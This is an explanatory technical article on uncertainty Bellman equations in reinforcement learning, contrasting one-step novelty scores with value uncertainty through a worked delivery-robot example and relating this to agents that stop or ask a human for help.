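# From unfamiliar states to uncertain futures: uncertainty Bellman equations and early stopping

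## What is the difference between an unfamiliar state and an uncertain future?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or game-playing program, learns how to act from numerical rewards. The agent often has to act in situations where it has little data, and researchers have devised many ways to measure how little. The simplest measures score only the agent's current situation. In *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018) proposed a formula that adds up local uncertainty over future steps to estimate how unsure the agent should be about its long-run reward.

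### Values and the Bellman equation

A delivery robot carries a parcel from a lift, along a corridor, to a door. The lift, the corridor and the door are its *states*. In each state it has two *actions*, driving forward and waiting. A *policy*, written π, is the rule for choosing an action in each state. Here the policy is always to drive forward. In four runs out of five, the door opens, and the robot hands over the parcel and collects a *reward* of 10. In the other runs, the door stays shut and the run ends with no reward. No other step earns a reward.

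The *return* of a run is the sum of the rewards the robot collects, with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its weight for each step of delay, so a run from the lift returns either 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 or 0. The *value* of a state, V, is the expected return from that state under the policy. For the lift it is 0.8 × 8.1 = 6.48. Q is the expected return from a state when the first action is also given and the policy is followed afterwards. Waiting once at the lift and then driving forward delays any reward by one step, so Q(lift, wait) is 0.9 × 6.48, or about 5.83.

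Nobody has to trace whole runs to find these numbers. The Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the value of the state that follows it:

V(s) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

Here s is the current state, r the reward for the next step, s′ the next state, and E the average over the policy's choice of action and the environment's response. Working backwards from the door gives V(door) = 0.8 × 10 = 8, V(corridor) = 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and V(lift) = 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48, as before. The lift's value depends on what happens at the door through a chain of one-step equations.

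This calculation requires knowing the odds at the door, but *temporal-difference learning* does not. After each step, the agent moves its estimate V(s) slightly towards the target r + γV(s′), which is the reward it just received plus its discounted current estimate for the next state. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the example of a driver who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip home. After 25 minutes the driver is still in a traffic jam and expects to need another 25. A temporal-difference method immediately shifts the office estimate from 30 minutes towards 50, whereas a method that waits for complete returns would correct it only once the driver got home.

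Training one estimate towards another in this way is called *bootstrapping*. It lets an agent learn from incomplete sequences of experience, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). But an error in the estimate for the next state passes into the estimate for the current one.

### Chance and ignorance

A robot that knows the exact odds at the door still cannot predict whether today's run will return 8.1 or 0, and more data will not help. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty. In *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) attribute it to random transitions between states and any randomness in the agent's choice of actions. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data accumulate.

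As an example of epistemic uncertainty, suppose the robot has never tried the door, and two possibilities are equally likely: the door opens nine times in ten, or one time in ten. The lift has a value of 7.29 in the first case and 0.81 in the second. A set of candidate models like this, with a probability for each given the data so far, is a *posterior over models*. If the robot tries the door once and it opens, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the model in which the door usually opens from 0.5 to 0.9.

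Each candidate model has its own V, so a posterior over models gives a distribution over values. Value uncertainty is the spread of that distribution, which Luis and colleagues measure by its variance. Because each value is an expected return, value uncertainty does not include luck at the door on a particular day.

### One-step novelty

A one-step novelty score measures how unfamiliar the current state or action is, without taking later steps into account. When there are only a few states, an agent can count its visits to each one. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, mention 1/n and 1/√n as scores from earlier work, where n is the number of visits to a state. Counting stops being useful when the states are camera images, because most images occur at most once.

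Other scores measure how closely an input resembles the training data. The survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) describes a collision-avoidance system with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The system uses the autoencoder to decide whether the current image is close enough to the training images for the robot to rely on the system's prediction.

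Burda and colleagues proposed random network distillation (RND), which scores novelty without counts or a direct comparison with stored data. It uses two neural networks. The target network has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of arbitrary numbers. The predictor network learns to reproduce those numbers on the observations the agent has collected. The novelty score is the predictor's squared error, which tends to be smaller on observations similar to those it trained on. To test this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The error on new images of that other digit fell as the number of its training examples rose.

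Predicting the output of a fixed random network avoids some of the errors that come with predicting the next observation. A network that predicts the next observation also makes errors when the environment is random. An agent that earns a bonus for such errors could end up in front of a television showing static, since no amount of practice makes the next frame predictable. A fixed network always gives the same output for the same input, so this aleatoric error disappears. If the predictor has a suitable architecture, error from a model too limited to represent the answer disappears too, but error from imperfect training remains.

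RND takes little compute because it needs only one trained predictor and a single forward pass over a batch of observations, whereas an ensemble needs several separately trained models. It also needs no model of transitions and no knowledge of the agent's planned actions. However, the score is hard to interpret. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) describes it as an unnormalised distance in a learned space, and adds that how fast it falls with repeated visits depends on the details of training. Anyone who wants a robot to stop above a certain score would have to find the threshold by experiment.

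### A familiar corridor and a repainted wall

Now suppose the delivery robot has driven from the lift to the door a thousand times on other duties, each time waiting there without trying to go through. The lift's count-based novelty score is 1/1000, so it is a very familiar state. Its value is still highly uncertain, because under the policy of driving forward it could be either 7.29 or 0.81, and the robot has no evidence from those trips about which is correct.

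In *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025) illustrate value uncertainty with a case of this kind. They contrast it with "myopic" uncertainty, their term for estimates that ignore later steps. Their data came from an agent that moved along a chain of states and always took action *a*. They trained 128 value networks from different random starting weights and used the disagreement between them to measure uncertainty about the values of policies that would eventually take a different action, *b*, which was not in the data. Even for action *a*, which the data covered, disagreement was highest early in the chain, where the agent still had many chances to take *b*, and low near the end.

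Value uncertainty therefore depends on both the state and the policy. If the delivery robot plans to drive to the door and wait there as usual, its return is zero under both candidate models, so the value uncertainty at the lift is zero. The novelty score is the same under either plan. Value uncertainty also depends on the rewards. If the parcel were worth nothing, every value would be certain even if the odds at the door were completely unknown.

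Choshen, Fox and Loewenstein (2018), in *DORA The Explorer*, made a similar complaint that visit counts judge an action only "one step ahead". They wanted a count that also reflects how much the agent could still learn further along. Their method uses temporal-difference updates to learn the values of an imaginary task in which every reward is zero. The estimates all start at 1 but the true values are 0, so whatever remains of the initial 1 reflects what the agent has yet to discover, both at the current step and later on. They tested the idea on a tree in which a single starting action leads to k possible endings. Once the agent has seen every ending once, an ordinary counter for the starting action stands at k, while their generalised counter stands at roughly one.

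That method spreads novelty from later states to earlier ones. The result is close to value uncertainty but not the same, because it doesn't include the rewards of the real task. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*. They compute a local novelty signal and pass it back through a separate network to estimate what they call "reachable novelty".

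Bootstrapping is another reason to look beyond the present state. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) accepts visit counts as an estimate of the uncertainty in a single reward or transition, at least where states and actions are discrete, but they are not enough for a learned value. That value is trained on a target that includes an estimate for the next state, so its uncertainty also depends on how uncertain the target is. The value of a state can therefore be uncertain even when there is plenty of data for that state.

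In the opposite mismatch, a state is unfamiliar but its value is not uncertain. Suppose someone paints the corridor wall bright orange overnight. The robot's camera now delivers images unlike any in its training data, so a novelty score computed from those images may well jump. But the floor and the route are the same, and the policy ignores colour. If the robot already has ample data on the door, it has nothing left to learn about its return, so its value uncertainty is zero.

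Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, discuss a similar case, a drone whose policy is insensitive to colour and lighting. They argue that an alarm on such a drone should respond to a change in the density of obstacles but not to a change of colour. They count a new set of environments as out of distribution (different from the training data in a way that matters) only if the policy's expected cost is higher there than in training. Their detector judges this from the costs of completed runs, often within a handful of trials. This avoids the false alarm over the paint, but the robot has to incur the higher costs before the detector can respond to them.

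Value uncertainty at the orange wall also depends on the agent's assumptions about which differences matter, and is only as good as those assumptions. If the posterior treats colour as irrelevant, everything the robot learned about the old corridor carries over. But if it treats every new image as a new state, the robot has no data on the orange corridor, and its value uncertainty will be as high as the novelty score.

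### Why this matters to an agent that can stop

Most research on these scores concerns exploration, where the agent seeks out uncertainty. An agent that may stop or ask for help can instead use the scores as a warning. Luis and colleagues' algorithm, for example, can either seek or avoid uncertainty, depending on one setting. Robotics research already offers possible responses to a warning. Farid and colleagues suggest that a drone in unfamiliar surroundings could switch to a highly conservative policy or stop operating, and *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* mentions a fail-safe mode and handing control to a human operator.

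A robot that stops only when its current state is unfamiliar would halt at the orange wall and call for help unnecessarily. On the way to the untried door, it would drive on from the lift and raise the alarm only when it arrived. That may be acceptable, since a robot can usually wait at a door. But if a gate in the corridor locked behind it, the lift would be the last place where it could turn back, and an alarm at the door would come too late.

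Zanger and colleagues tested agents that could reject a task only in the starting state, before taking a step. Most combinations of task and layout appeared in the training data, so the starting state was rarely unfamiliar. They concluded that myopic uncertainty "is not sufficient" in this setting.

Evidence on robot failures also suggests that unfamiliarity predicts failure poorly. *RoboMD* (2024) reports that many failures occur within the training distribution and that many unfamiliar inputs do no harm. The study's detectors of unfamiliar input missed many failures and raised many false alarms. These results count against using novelty as a general alarm, but they do not by themselves justify using value uncertainty. If a robot's value estimate already reflects that the door never opens, the robot has no value uncertainty even though it fails on every run.

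Value uncertainty also takes more to compute than novelty, because it requires a policy, a reward and some account of how one state leads to another, and an agent may have any of these wrong. The question is whether, even with such errors, the uncertainty accumulated over the steps an agent expects to take is a better basis for deciding to stop or ask for help than the novelty of its current state.

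## How uncertain is a value when the rules of the environment are uncertain?

The delivery robot in the previous section had only two candidate models of the untried door, so its value uncertainty is easy to work out. The value of the lift is 7.29 or 0.81 with equal probability, which gives a mean of 4.05 and a variance of about 10.5. In most tasks the number of candidate models is infinite, because each unknown probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The definition of value uncertainty stays the same:

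U(s) = Var[ V(s) ]

The variance is taken over models drawn from the posterior, with the policy π held fixed. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) aim to estimate this variance in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, and O'Donoghue and colleagues define uncertainty the same way for Q-values. Calculating it requires a posterior over models and a way to derive the spread of values from that posterior.

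### From counts to a posterior

When states and actions are few enough to list in a table, the agent can count how often each action in each state led to each next state. A *Dirichlet distribution* turns these counts into a probability distribution over the unknown transition probabilities. It has one parameter α_k for each possible next state k. This parameter is the number of observed transitions to k plus a starting number that represents the agent's prior belief. If α_0 is the sum of the parameters, then:

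mean of p_k = α_k / α_0

variance of p_k = α_k (α_0 − α_k) / (α_0² (α_0 + 1))

Suppose the robot starts with a count of 1 each for "the door opens" and "the door stays shut", which makes every probability of opening equally plausible. The table shows its posterior if the door then opens on 80% of tries.

| Tries | Times opened | Mean probability of opening | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
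| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.289 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.0144 | 0.120 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.79 | 0.0016 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 | 0.00016 | 0.013 |

Once the starting numbers stop mattering much, ten times as much data cuts the variance to about a tenth and the standard deviation to about a third.

For rewards, a common choice is a Gaussian posterior over the mean reward. Suppose single rewards vary around their mean with variance σ², and the prior for the mean has variance ρ². After n rewards, the posterior variance of the mean is 1 / (1/ρ² + n/σ²). With ρ² = 25 and σ² = 4, the variance falls to 0.96 after four rewards and to about 0.25 after sixteen.

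This set-up usually assumes what *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999) calls parameter independence, meaning that the prior treats the unknown probabilities for each state and action as independent of all the others. Dearden and colleagues showed that the posterior then has the same property, so the agent can update each set of counts separately. But nothing the robot learns at one door carries over to another. A Dirichlet prior over many states also needs many observations before it rules out the states that an action never reaches. For this case, they offered a sparse version, which assumes that only a few next states are possible.

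### A corridor and a door, worked by hand

Suppose a cleaning trolley sometimes blocks the robot's corridor and ends the run. Let p be the probability that the robot gets from the corridor to the door, and q the probability that the door opens. A delivery earns a known reward of 10, and γ is 0.9 as before. Then V(door) = 10q and V(corridor) = 0.9 × p × 10q = 9pq.

The robot has driven down the corridor eight times and reached the door seven times. It has tried the door twice, and the door opened once. Adding the starting 1s gives Dirichlet parameters of (8, 2) for the corridor and (2, 2) for the door. So p has mean 0.8 and variance 0.0145, while q has mean 0.5 and variance 0.05.

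The door's value has a mean of 5 and a variance of 100 × 0.05 = 5. For the corridor, p and q are independent, so the mean is 9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.6. The variance has three parts:

Var[9pq] = 81 × ( E[p]² Var[q] + E[q]² Var[p] + Var[p] Var[q] )

= 2.592 + 0.295 + 0.059 ≈ 2.95

About 88% of the uncertainty about the corridor's value comes from the door, which a visit count for the corridor doesn't reflect. Another thousand trips down the corridor, with the robot reaching the door on 80% of them, would lower the variance only from 2.95 to about 2.6. Another thousand tries at the door, with the door opening half the time, would lower the variance to about 0.31.

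The final part, 0.059, arises because an uncertain probability multiplies an uncertain later value. In longer tasks there are many such products, and if the policy can return to a state, the same unknown probability multiplies itself. In matrix form, the value under a fixed policy is

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ R

where P is the table of transition probabilities under the policy, R is the list of expected rewards and I is the identity matrix. V is linear in R but not in P. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, point out that the matrix inverse can turn a small error in P into a large error in V, particularly when γ is close to one.

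With a discount factor of 0.9, a machine that earns 1 per step and keeps running with probability p has value 1 / (1 − 0.9p), which is 2.70 for p = 0.7, 3.57 for p = 0.8 and 5.26 for p = 0.9. If p is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9, the mean value is 3.98, but the mean probability, 0.8, gives only 3.57. So in general, solving the mean model does not give an agent even the mean value, and calculating the variance requires still more information.

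### Sampling models and solving them

The most direct method avoids the algebra by simulating the definition:

1. Draw a complete model from the posterior, with transition probabilities from each Dirichlet distribution and a mean reward from each Gaussian.
2. Solve the Bellman equation for the fixed policy in that model, and record V for every state.
3. Repeat until there are N models and N values for each state.
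4. Take the mean and variance of those N values, state by state.

Each solved model gives one exact draw from the posterior over values, so the method doesn't require small errors, a bell-shaped distribution or a task without loops. Apart from any errors in the posterior itself, the only error comes from solving a finite number of models, N.

That error can still be large. Suppose the first four draws of (p, q) in the corridor example are (0.85, 0.30), (0.70, 0.65), (0.90, 0.50) and (0.75, 0.80). The corridor's values are then about 2.30, 4.10, 4.05 and 5.40. Their mean of 3.96 is not far from the correct 3.6, but their sample variance is 1.62 rather than 2.95.

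The error in the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of sampled models. *Monte-Carlo utility estimates for Bayesian reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis, 2013) gives the same rate for averages of sampled optimal values. If the values follow a bell curve, the typical relative error in the variance is √(2/(N − 1)), or about 47% with 10 models, 14% with 100 and 4.5% with 1,000. An agent that stops when the variance exceeds a fixed threshold would therefore need hundreds of models to avoid stopping or continuing because of sampling noise.

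Step 2 takes most of the computation. Luis and colleagues count N + 1 Bellman equations for the sampling method, one for each model and one for the mean value. With standard elimination, solving one equation exactly for S states takes on the order of S³ operations. For 64 states that is about 260,000 operations, so solving a thousand models is easy. For 10,000 states it is about a trillion operations per model. The posterior also changes with every new observation, so a learning agent has to keep repeating the calculation. O'Donoghue (2018) says in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* that methods that repeatedly sample and solve models are practical only for very small problems.

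### Cheaper ways to track the spread

One way to reduce computation is to do without models and keep a probability distribution for each Q-value. In *Bayesian Q-learning*, Dearden, Friedman and Russell (1998) assumed that the return after each state and action follows a normal distribution with an unknown mean, which is the Q-value, and an unknown precision (the inverse of the variance). Four numbers for each state and action describe the agent's beliefs about both.

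Those numbers are hard to update because after each step the agent has to bootstrap, filling in the rest of the return from its beliefs about the next state. The simpler of the paper's two rules, moment updating, treats the result as a return that the agent had observed. Dearden and colleagues found that this rule quickly makes the agent too confident. Suppose the robot keeps driving from the corridor to the door without ever trying to go through. Each arrival counts as another complete return, so the variance of the corridor's Q-value falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of trips, even though the robot has learned nothing about the door.

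Their more cautious rule, mixture updating, averages over the returns that might follow, weighted by their probability. It requires numerical integration, and they conjectured but did not prove that its estimates converge on the right values. In a maze with 264 states, agents using this rule collected an average reward of 818 in the first 20,000 steps, compared with 403 for agents that used moment updating and chose actions in the same way. On a small chain task, moment updating did better in the first 1,000 steps and mixture updating did better in the next 1,000. These experiments measured reward, not how close either rule came to the true posterior variance.

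Both rules also treat beliefs about different Q-values as independent. The paper acknowledges that this is probably wrong, because the Bellman equation links the values. If the door turns out to be locked, the corridor's value should fall too, but the agent's beliefs about the corridor change only when it next passes through.

A posterior over models keeps these links, since every sampled model has a consistent set of values. Dearden and colleagues moved to this approach in 1999, and Strens (2000) also placed the uncertainty in the model's parameters rather than in the returns. The 1999 paper calls the sample-and-solve method naive sampling and tests two main ways of making it cheaper:

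- *Reweighting* keeps the old models and their solutions. After each observation, models that gave it a high probability gain weight and the others lose weight. The agent samples new models only when the total weight falls too low.
- *Repair* redraws only the probabilities for the state and action that the agent has just tried, then corrects the values that this change affects most.

In a 56-state maze, naive sampling performed best but took about ten times as much computation as repair. Reweighting took about half as much computation as naive sampling, but it learned late and failed to converge in some runs. The paper also reports that a mean and variance can describe the posterior poorly. Early in learning, the sampled values were widely spread and strongly skewed, and a normal curve fitted them badly.

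These experiments used a different quantity from U(s), because Dearden and colleagues solved each sampled model for its best policy instead of evaluating one fixed policy. At the robot's untried door, going through is worth 9 in one candidate model and 1 in the other, so the variance is 16. If there is also a side entrance that is certainly worth 4, the best policy is worth 9 in the first model and 4 in the second, so the variance falls to 6.25. But the robot could only achieve those values if it knew which model was true. If it is committed to the untried door, the relevant variance for deciding whether to stop is 16.

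### A formula for small errors

Mannor and colleagues replaced sampling with a formula. They wrote the value as a series in the errors of the estimated model and kept only the terms up to second order. To that order, the variance for a fixed policy is

Var[V(s)] ≈ Σ_j X(s, j)² W(j)

X(s, j) is the expected discounted number of visits to state j, starting from s, in the estimated model. W(j) is the variance from uncertain transitions and rewards at j alone, with all later values held at their estimates.

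In the corridor example, W is 0.295 for the corridor and 5 for the door. The robot makes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 discounted visits to the door, so the formula gives 0.295 + 0.72² × 5 ≈ 2.89. The exact answer is 2.95, because the formula leaves out the 0.06 that comes from multiplying two uncertainties together. If the robot had only its starting 1s in both places, the formula would give 3.38 instead of 3.94, which is 14% too low.

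The main derivation uses classical statistics and assumes that the agent has tried every action the policy uses. The paper's electronic companion gives a Bayesian version with Dirichlet priors, which can also handle untried actions.

Mannor and colleagues tested the classical formula on records of 1.72 million customers of a mail-order catalogue company. They sorted customers into 64 states by how recently and how often they had bought and how much they had spent, then estimated the value of the company's existing mailing policy. The full data gave an average value of $28.54 per customer. When they split the data into 250 parts of about 657,000 observations each, 95% of the estimates lay between $26.59 and $30.49, a range wide enough to matter to the company even with that much data.

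The formula predicted this spread well at moderate discount factors. With γ = 0.98, the full-data value lay within one predicted standard deviation of the estimate 69% of the time, close to the 68% expected for a bell curve. With γ = 0.996 the figure fell to 63%, which Mannor and colleagues attribute to the terms they dropped.

The formula also doesn't apply when the policy was chosen using the same data, because optimisation favours actions whose estimated value is too high by luck. With about 1.6 million observations, this bias inflated the estimated value of the "best" mailing policy by about 6.3% of the true optimum. Mannor and colleagues recommend evaluating such a policy on separate data.

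A lack of data is the more serious problem for an agent that needs a warning. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004), *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, gives a condition under which the dropped terms are sure to shrink: the error in P must be smaller than (1 − γ)/γ. If we measure the error by the largest total error in any row of P, a two-outcome probability has to be correct to within about 0.056 when γ = 0.9, and to within 0.005 when γ = 0.99. In the table above, the standard deviation is 0.12 after ten tries at a door and still 0.013 after a thousand. The dropped terms can still shrink when the condition fails, and in a task without loops the series always ends after finitely many terms. But there is no guarantee in poorly explored states, where a robot would most need to know its uncertainty. The 2004 paper states that it is unclear how to estimate the variance when the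 second-order approximation is not valid. Uncertainty Bellman equations do not require small errors, but rely on other assumptions about how the uncertain parts of the model are related.

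## How does the uncertainty Bellman equation add up uncertainty over future steps?

The uncertainty Bellman equation (UBE) has the same form as the ordinary Bellman equation, but it adds up variances instead of rewards:

B(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ² E[ B(s′, a′) ]

The local uncertainty ν is the part of the variance that comes from taking action a in state s. E averages over the next state s′ under the *mean model* p̄, the transition probabilities averaged over the posterior, and over the next action a′ under the policy. The discount factor is squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ².

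O'Donoghue and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, B is never smaller than the true posterior variance of Q(s, a). An agent can therefore solve one extra Bellman equation instead of sampling hundreds of models and solving each one. However, B can be far larger than the true variance.

### What the proof assumes

The paper makes two assumptions. First, the agent never visits the same state twice in an episode, meaning one run of the task. Any task with a fixed number of steps, H, satisfies this if each state is replaced by H copies, one for each time step. Second, every mean reward lies between −Rmax and Rmax, where Rmax is known. Every Q-value therefore lies between −Qmax and Qmax, where Qmax = H × Rmax.

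The proof also requires the rewards and transition probabilities at the current state to be independent of the values of later states. O'Donoghue and colleagues derive this from the first assumption, since later values then depend only on rewards and transitions further along. But the first assumption doesn't guarantee independence. If the same careless cleaner leaves trolleys in every corridor, the chance of a blockage in this corridor is correlated with the chance in the next, even if the robot never turns back.

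Zhou, Li and Wang (2019) state the missing conditions in *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Estimated Uncertainty and Conservative Policy Optimization*. Uncertainty about one state must be independent of uncertainty about any other, and within a state the mean reward must be independent of the transition probabilities. Separate Dirichlet posteriors for each state and action, like those in the corridor example, satisfy the first condition for transitions. The conditions do not hold when a robot retraces its steps or learns about one door from another.

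### The variance inequality

The starting point is the Bellman equation for Q-values in a model drawn from the posterior:

Q(s, a) = μ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) π(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′)

Here μ is the mean reward, P is the model's transition probability, and the sum is over next states and actions. The original proof leaves out the discount factor γ, but including it changes only the powers of γ.

The corridor example shows how much each step of the proof adds to the bound. The chance p of reaching the door has mean 0.8 and variance 0.01455, and the chance q that the door opens has mean 0.5 and variance 0.05. The corridor's value has a true variance of 2.95, which is also the variance of the Q-value for driving forward, because the policy always drives forward. The next state is either the door or a blocked run, which is worth 0.

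1. *Separate the reward.* The mean reward is independent of everything else in the equation, so its variance simply adds to the variance of the sum. This step is exact. In the corridor, the reward is certainly 0 and adds nothing.

2. *Break up the sum.* The terms for different next states are correlated, because a higher probability of one means a lower probability of another. The proof avoids calculating these correlations by using Jensen's inequality, which implies that the square of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squares. With p̄π as the weights, the variance of the sum is at most Σ p̄π Var[PQ′] / p̄², where Q′ is short for Q(s′, a′). This is the first place where slack enters. In the corridor, it raises 2.95 to 3.68.

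3. *Separate this step from later ones.* Because P and Q′ are independent, Var[PQ′] = Var[P] E[Q′²] + p̄² Var[Q′]. The first part comes from not knowing where the action leads, and the second from not knowing what the next state is worth. This step is exact too.

4. *Replace later values with their maximum.* The proof replaces E[Q′²] with Qmax², so that the local term no longer depends on any later value. This is the second source of slack.

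Together these steps give the variance inequality:

Var[Q(s, a)] ≤ ν(s, a) + γ² Σ p̄(s′|s, a) π(a′|s′) Var[Q(s′, a′)]

ν(s, a) = Var[μ(s, a)] + γ² Qmax² Σ Var[P(s′|s, a)] / p̄(s′|s, a)

The last sum is over next states only. Dividing by p̄ is safe even when a next state is very unlikely, because the variance of a probability divided by its mean is never more than 1. If p̄ is 0, that state has probability 0 under every model in the posterior, so the agent can drop the term.

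Most of the slack in the corridor's bound comes from step 4. A delivery earns 10, so 10 is a valid choice for Qmax, and Qmax² is 100, while the mean square of the door's value is only 30. The gap is larger for the blocked run, because its value is certainly 0 but the formula treats it as though it could be 10. Step 4 raises the bound from 3.68 to 10.60. If the robot uses the general formula Qmax = H × Rmax, with three steps from the lift to a delivery, Qmax is 30 and the bound is 69.5. The corridor's value always lies between 0 and 9, so its variance can't exceed 20.25 under any posterior.

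### From an inequality to an equation

The inequality has unknown variances on both sides. O'Donoghue and colleagues replace them with B and turn the inequality into an equation. An agent can solve this equation backwards from the end of the episode, where B is 0.

At the door, the mean reward is 10q and the run then ends, so ν(door) = 100 × 0.05 = 5 and B(door) = 5. For the corridor, with Qmax = 10:

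ν(corridor) = 0.81 × 100 × (0.01455/0.8 + 0.01455/0.2) = 7.36

B(corridor) = 7.36 + 0.81 × 0.8 × 5 = 10.60

Suppose the robot always gets from the lift to the corridor. The lift is then completely familiar, so ν(lift) is 0. But B(lift) is 0.81 × 10.60 = 8.59, so the robot still gets a warning there about uncertainty at later steps.

The proof that B is an upper bound also works backwards. After the final step, the true variance and B are both 0. Suppose B is at least as large as the true variance everywhere at step h + 1. By the inequality, the true variance at step h is at most ν plus a weighted sum of the true variances at step h + 1. None of the weights is negative, so replacing those variances with B cannot reduce the total, and the new total is B at step h. Repeating the argument extends the bound to the first step.

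Each state's bound also includes the excess from every later state that the policy may reach, so the lift's bound includes most of the corridor's excess.

In this example, the excess also misrepresents where the uncertainty comes from. The door accounts for only 31% of B, compared with about 88% of the true variance. The thousand extra corridor trips would cut B from 10.60 to 3.32, though they barely lower the true variance. A robot that used B to decide what to learn next could spend its time in the corridor when it should be trying the door.

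### Why the equation adds variances

Many exploration methods give the agent a bonus at each step, proportional to a standard deviation, and add up these bonuses. O'Donoghue and colleagues use a small decision problem to show what goes wrong. An agent chooses between two actions whose consequences it knows, apart from the rewards. The first leads to a single reward with variance σ². The second leads to a chain of H smaller rewards, each with variance σ²/H.

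After the agent has tried each action n times, the posterior variance of the first action's value is σ²/n. Each of the H mean rewards on the chain has posterior variance σ²/(Hn), so the second action's value also has variance σ²/n, and the agent is equally sure about both. The UBE gives exactly these variances because the transitions are known, so the steps that can create slack create none here.

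Adding standard deviations instead of variances makes the chain's uncertainty √H times too large. Each reward on the chain contributes σ/√(Hn), so the H rewards add up to σ√(H/n) instead of σ/√n. With σ = 1, n = 100 and H = 10, the true standard deviation is 0.1 for both actions, but the sum for the chain is 0.316. The agent would have to try the chain ten times as often as the single reward before the two bonuses were equal.

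Independent errors partly cancel, since an agent that has overestimated one reward on the chain may well have underestimated another. The variance of the sum of independent errors is the sum of their variances. Standard deviations add up only when all the errors move together, as they might if one faulty sensor distorted every reward in the same way.

In a simulation with H = 10, O'Donoghue and colleagues gave the first action a mean value of 1 and the chain a mean value of 0. One agent used the UBE with Thompson sampling, which draws a random value for each action from a bell curve with the estimated mean and variance, then takes the action with the highest value drawn. The other agent added a bonus based on summed standard deviations. Averaged over 500 runs, the UBE agent quickly settled on the better action. The bonus agent took much longer and had significantly higher *regret*, the reward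 lost compared with always choosing the best action.

The same mistake would affect an agent that can stop. If it asks for help whenever the standard deviation of a value exceeds 0.2, summing standard deviations would make it accept the single reward but ask for help with the chain, only because the chain has more steps.

### Turning a novelty score into a local term

The formula for ν requires a posterior, but in a table a visit count can stand in for it. Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, set out the steps for a Dirichlet posterior. The variance of each transition probability is at most α_k/α_0², and its mean is α_k/α_0. Dividing one by the other gives at most 1/α_0, which is no more than 1/n for a state and action with n visits. If there are |S| possible next states, and single rewards have variance σ_r², then

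ν(s, a) ≤ (σ_r² + Qmax² |S|) / n

in the undiscounted case. So the local term is a constant divided by the visit count. Derman and colleagues find the same form in a different setting, where the agent plans for the worst transition probabilities within a plausible set. A novelty score of 1/√n behaves like a standard deviation, so an agent has to square it before using it in the recursion.

For large problems, O'Donoghue and colleagues estimate 1/n from the features of a neural network. The last layer of a Q-network typically takes a list of numbers, φ(s), and multiplies it by a set of weights for each action. If the features are fixed, fitting those weights is ordinary linear regression, and the variance of the prediction for a state is proportional to

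φᵀ Σ φ, where Σ = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹

Φ is a table of the features of every state in which the agent has taken the action. Suppose there are two features, and the agent has taken the action 100 times in states with features (1, 0) and four times in states with features (0, 1). The formula gives 0.01 for the first kind of state and 0.25 for the second, which is 1/n, where n is the number of times the agent has taken the action in that kind of state. For a new state with features (0.6, 0.8), it gives 0.36 × 0.01 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.164, as if the agent had taken the action there about six times. Taking the action there once raises this equivalent count by exactly one. The agent can update Σ after each step with a short matrix calculation, without storing its past data.

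This estimate treats the errors in the training targets as independent and equally large, and it ignores any uncertainty about the features themselves. O'Donoghue and colleagues see learned features as an advantage because a network trained to predict value may learn to ignore changes that don't matter, such as a new background. The local uncertainty could then be low for the robot at the repainted wall, even though the image is unfamiliar. But it could also be low for a hazard that the network has never had to represent.

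Any other novelty score can replace 1/n. In *Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization*, Imagawa, Hiraoka and Tsuruoka (2019) used the squared prediction error from random network distillation as the local term. In a small grid world, their agent learned more efficiently than one that added the same score to its rewards in the usual way. They also compared it with a version that used exact visit counts, and concluded that a better estimate of local uncertainty could improve the method.

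### What sets the scale?

A visit count has no units, but the variance of a value is in squared units of reward, so the constant that multiplies 1/n has to convert between them. The constant from the proof, σ_r² + Qmax²|S|, is usually enormous. In the corridor, with a known reward, Qmax = 10, two next states and eight trips, the discounted local term is 0.81 × 200/8 = 20.25. B is then 23.5, which is again larger than the variance can be.

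Imagawa and colleagues describe this constant as "too loose in most cases" and note that practical versions of the UBE choose the scale heuristically. O'Donoghue and colleagues tried several scale factors for Atari video games and used 0.01 for nearly all their experiments because it made agents explore well. With a factor chosen this way, B is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound, and its square root may be far from the typical error in a value.

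How much this matters depends on the stopping rule. If the robot asks for help in the 5% of states with the highest B, multiplying every local term by the same factor doesn't change when it asks. But if the robot compares the loss it risks by carrying on with a penalty for asking, say two units of reward, B must be in the right units for the comparison to make sense.

No single constant can be right for every state, because uncertainty about where an action leads matters only if the possible destinations differ in value. If a corridor ends at one of two doors that are certain to be worth the same, the robot doesn't need to know which one it will reach. The formula for ν doesn't account for this, because it allows every destination a value as high as Qmax.

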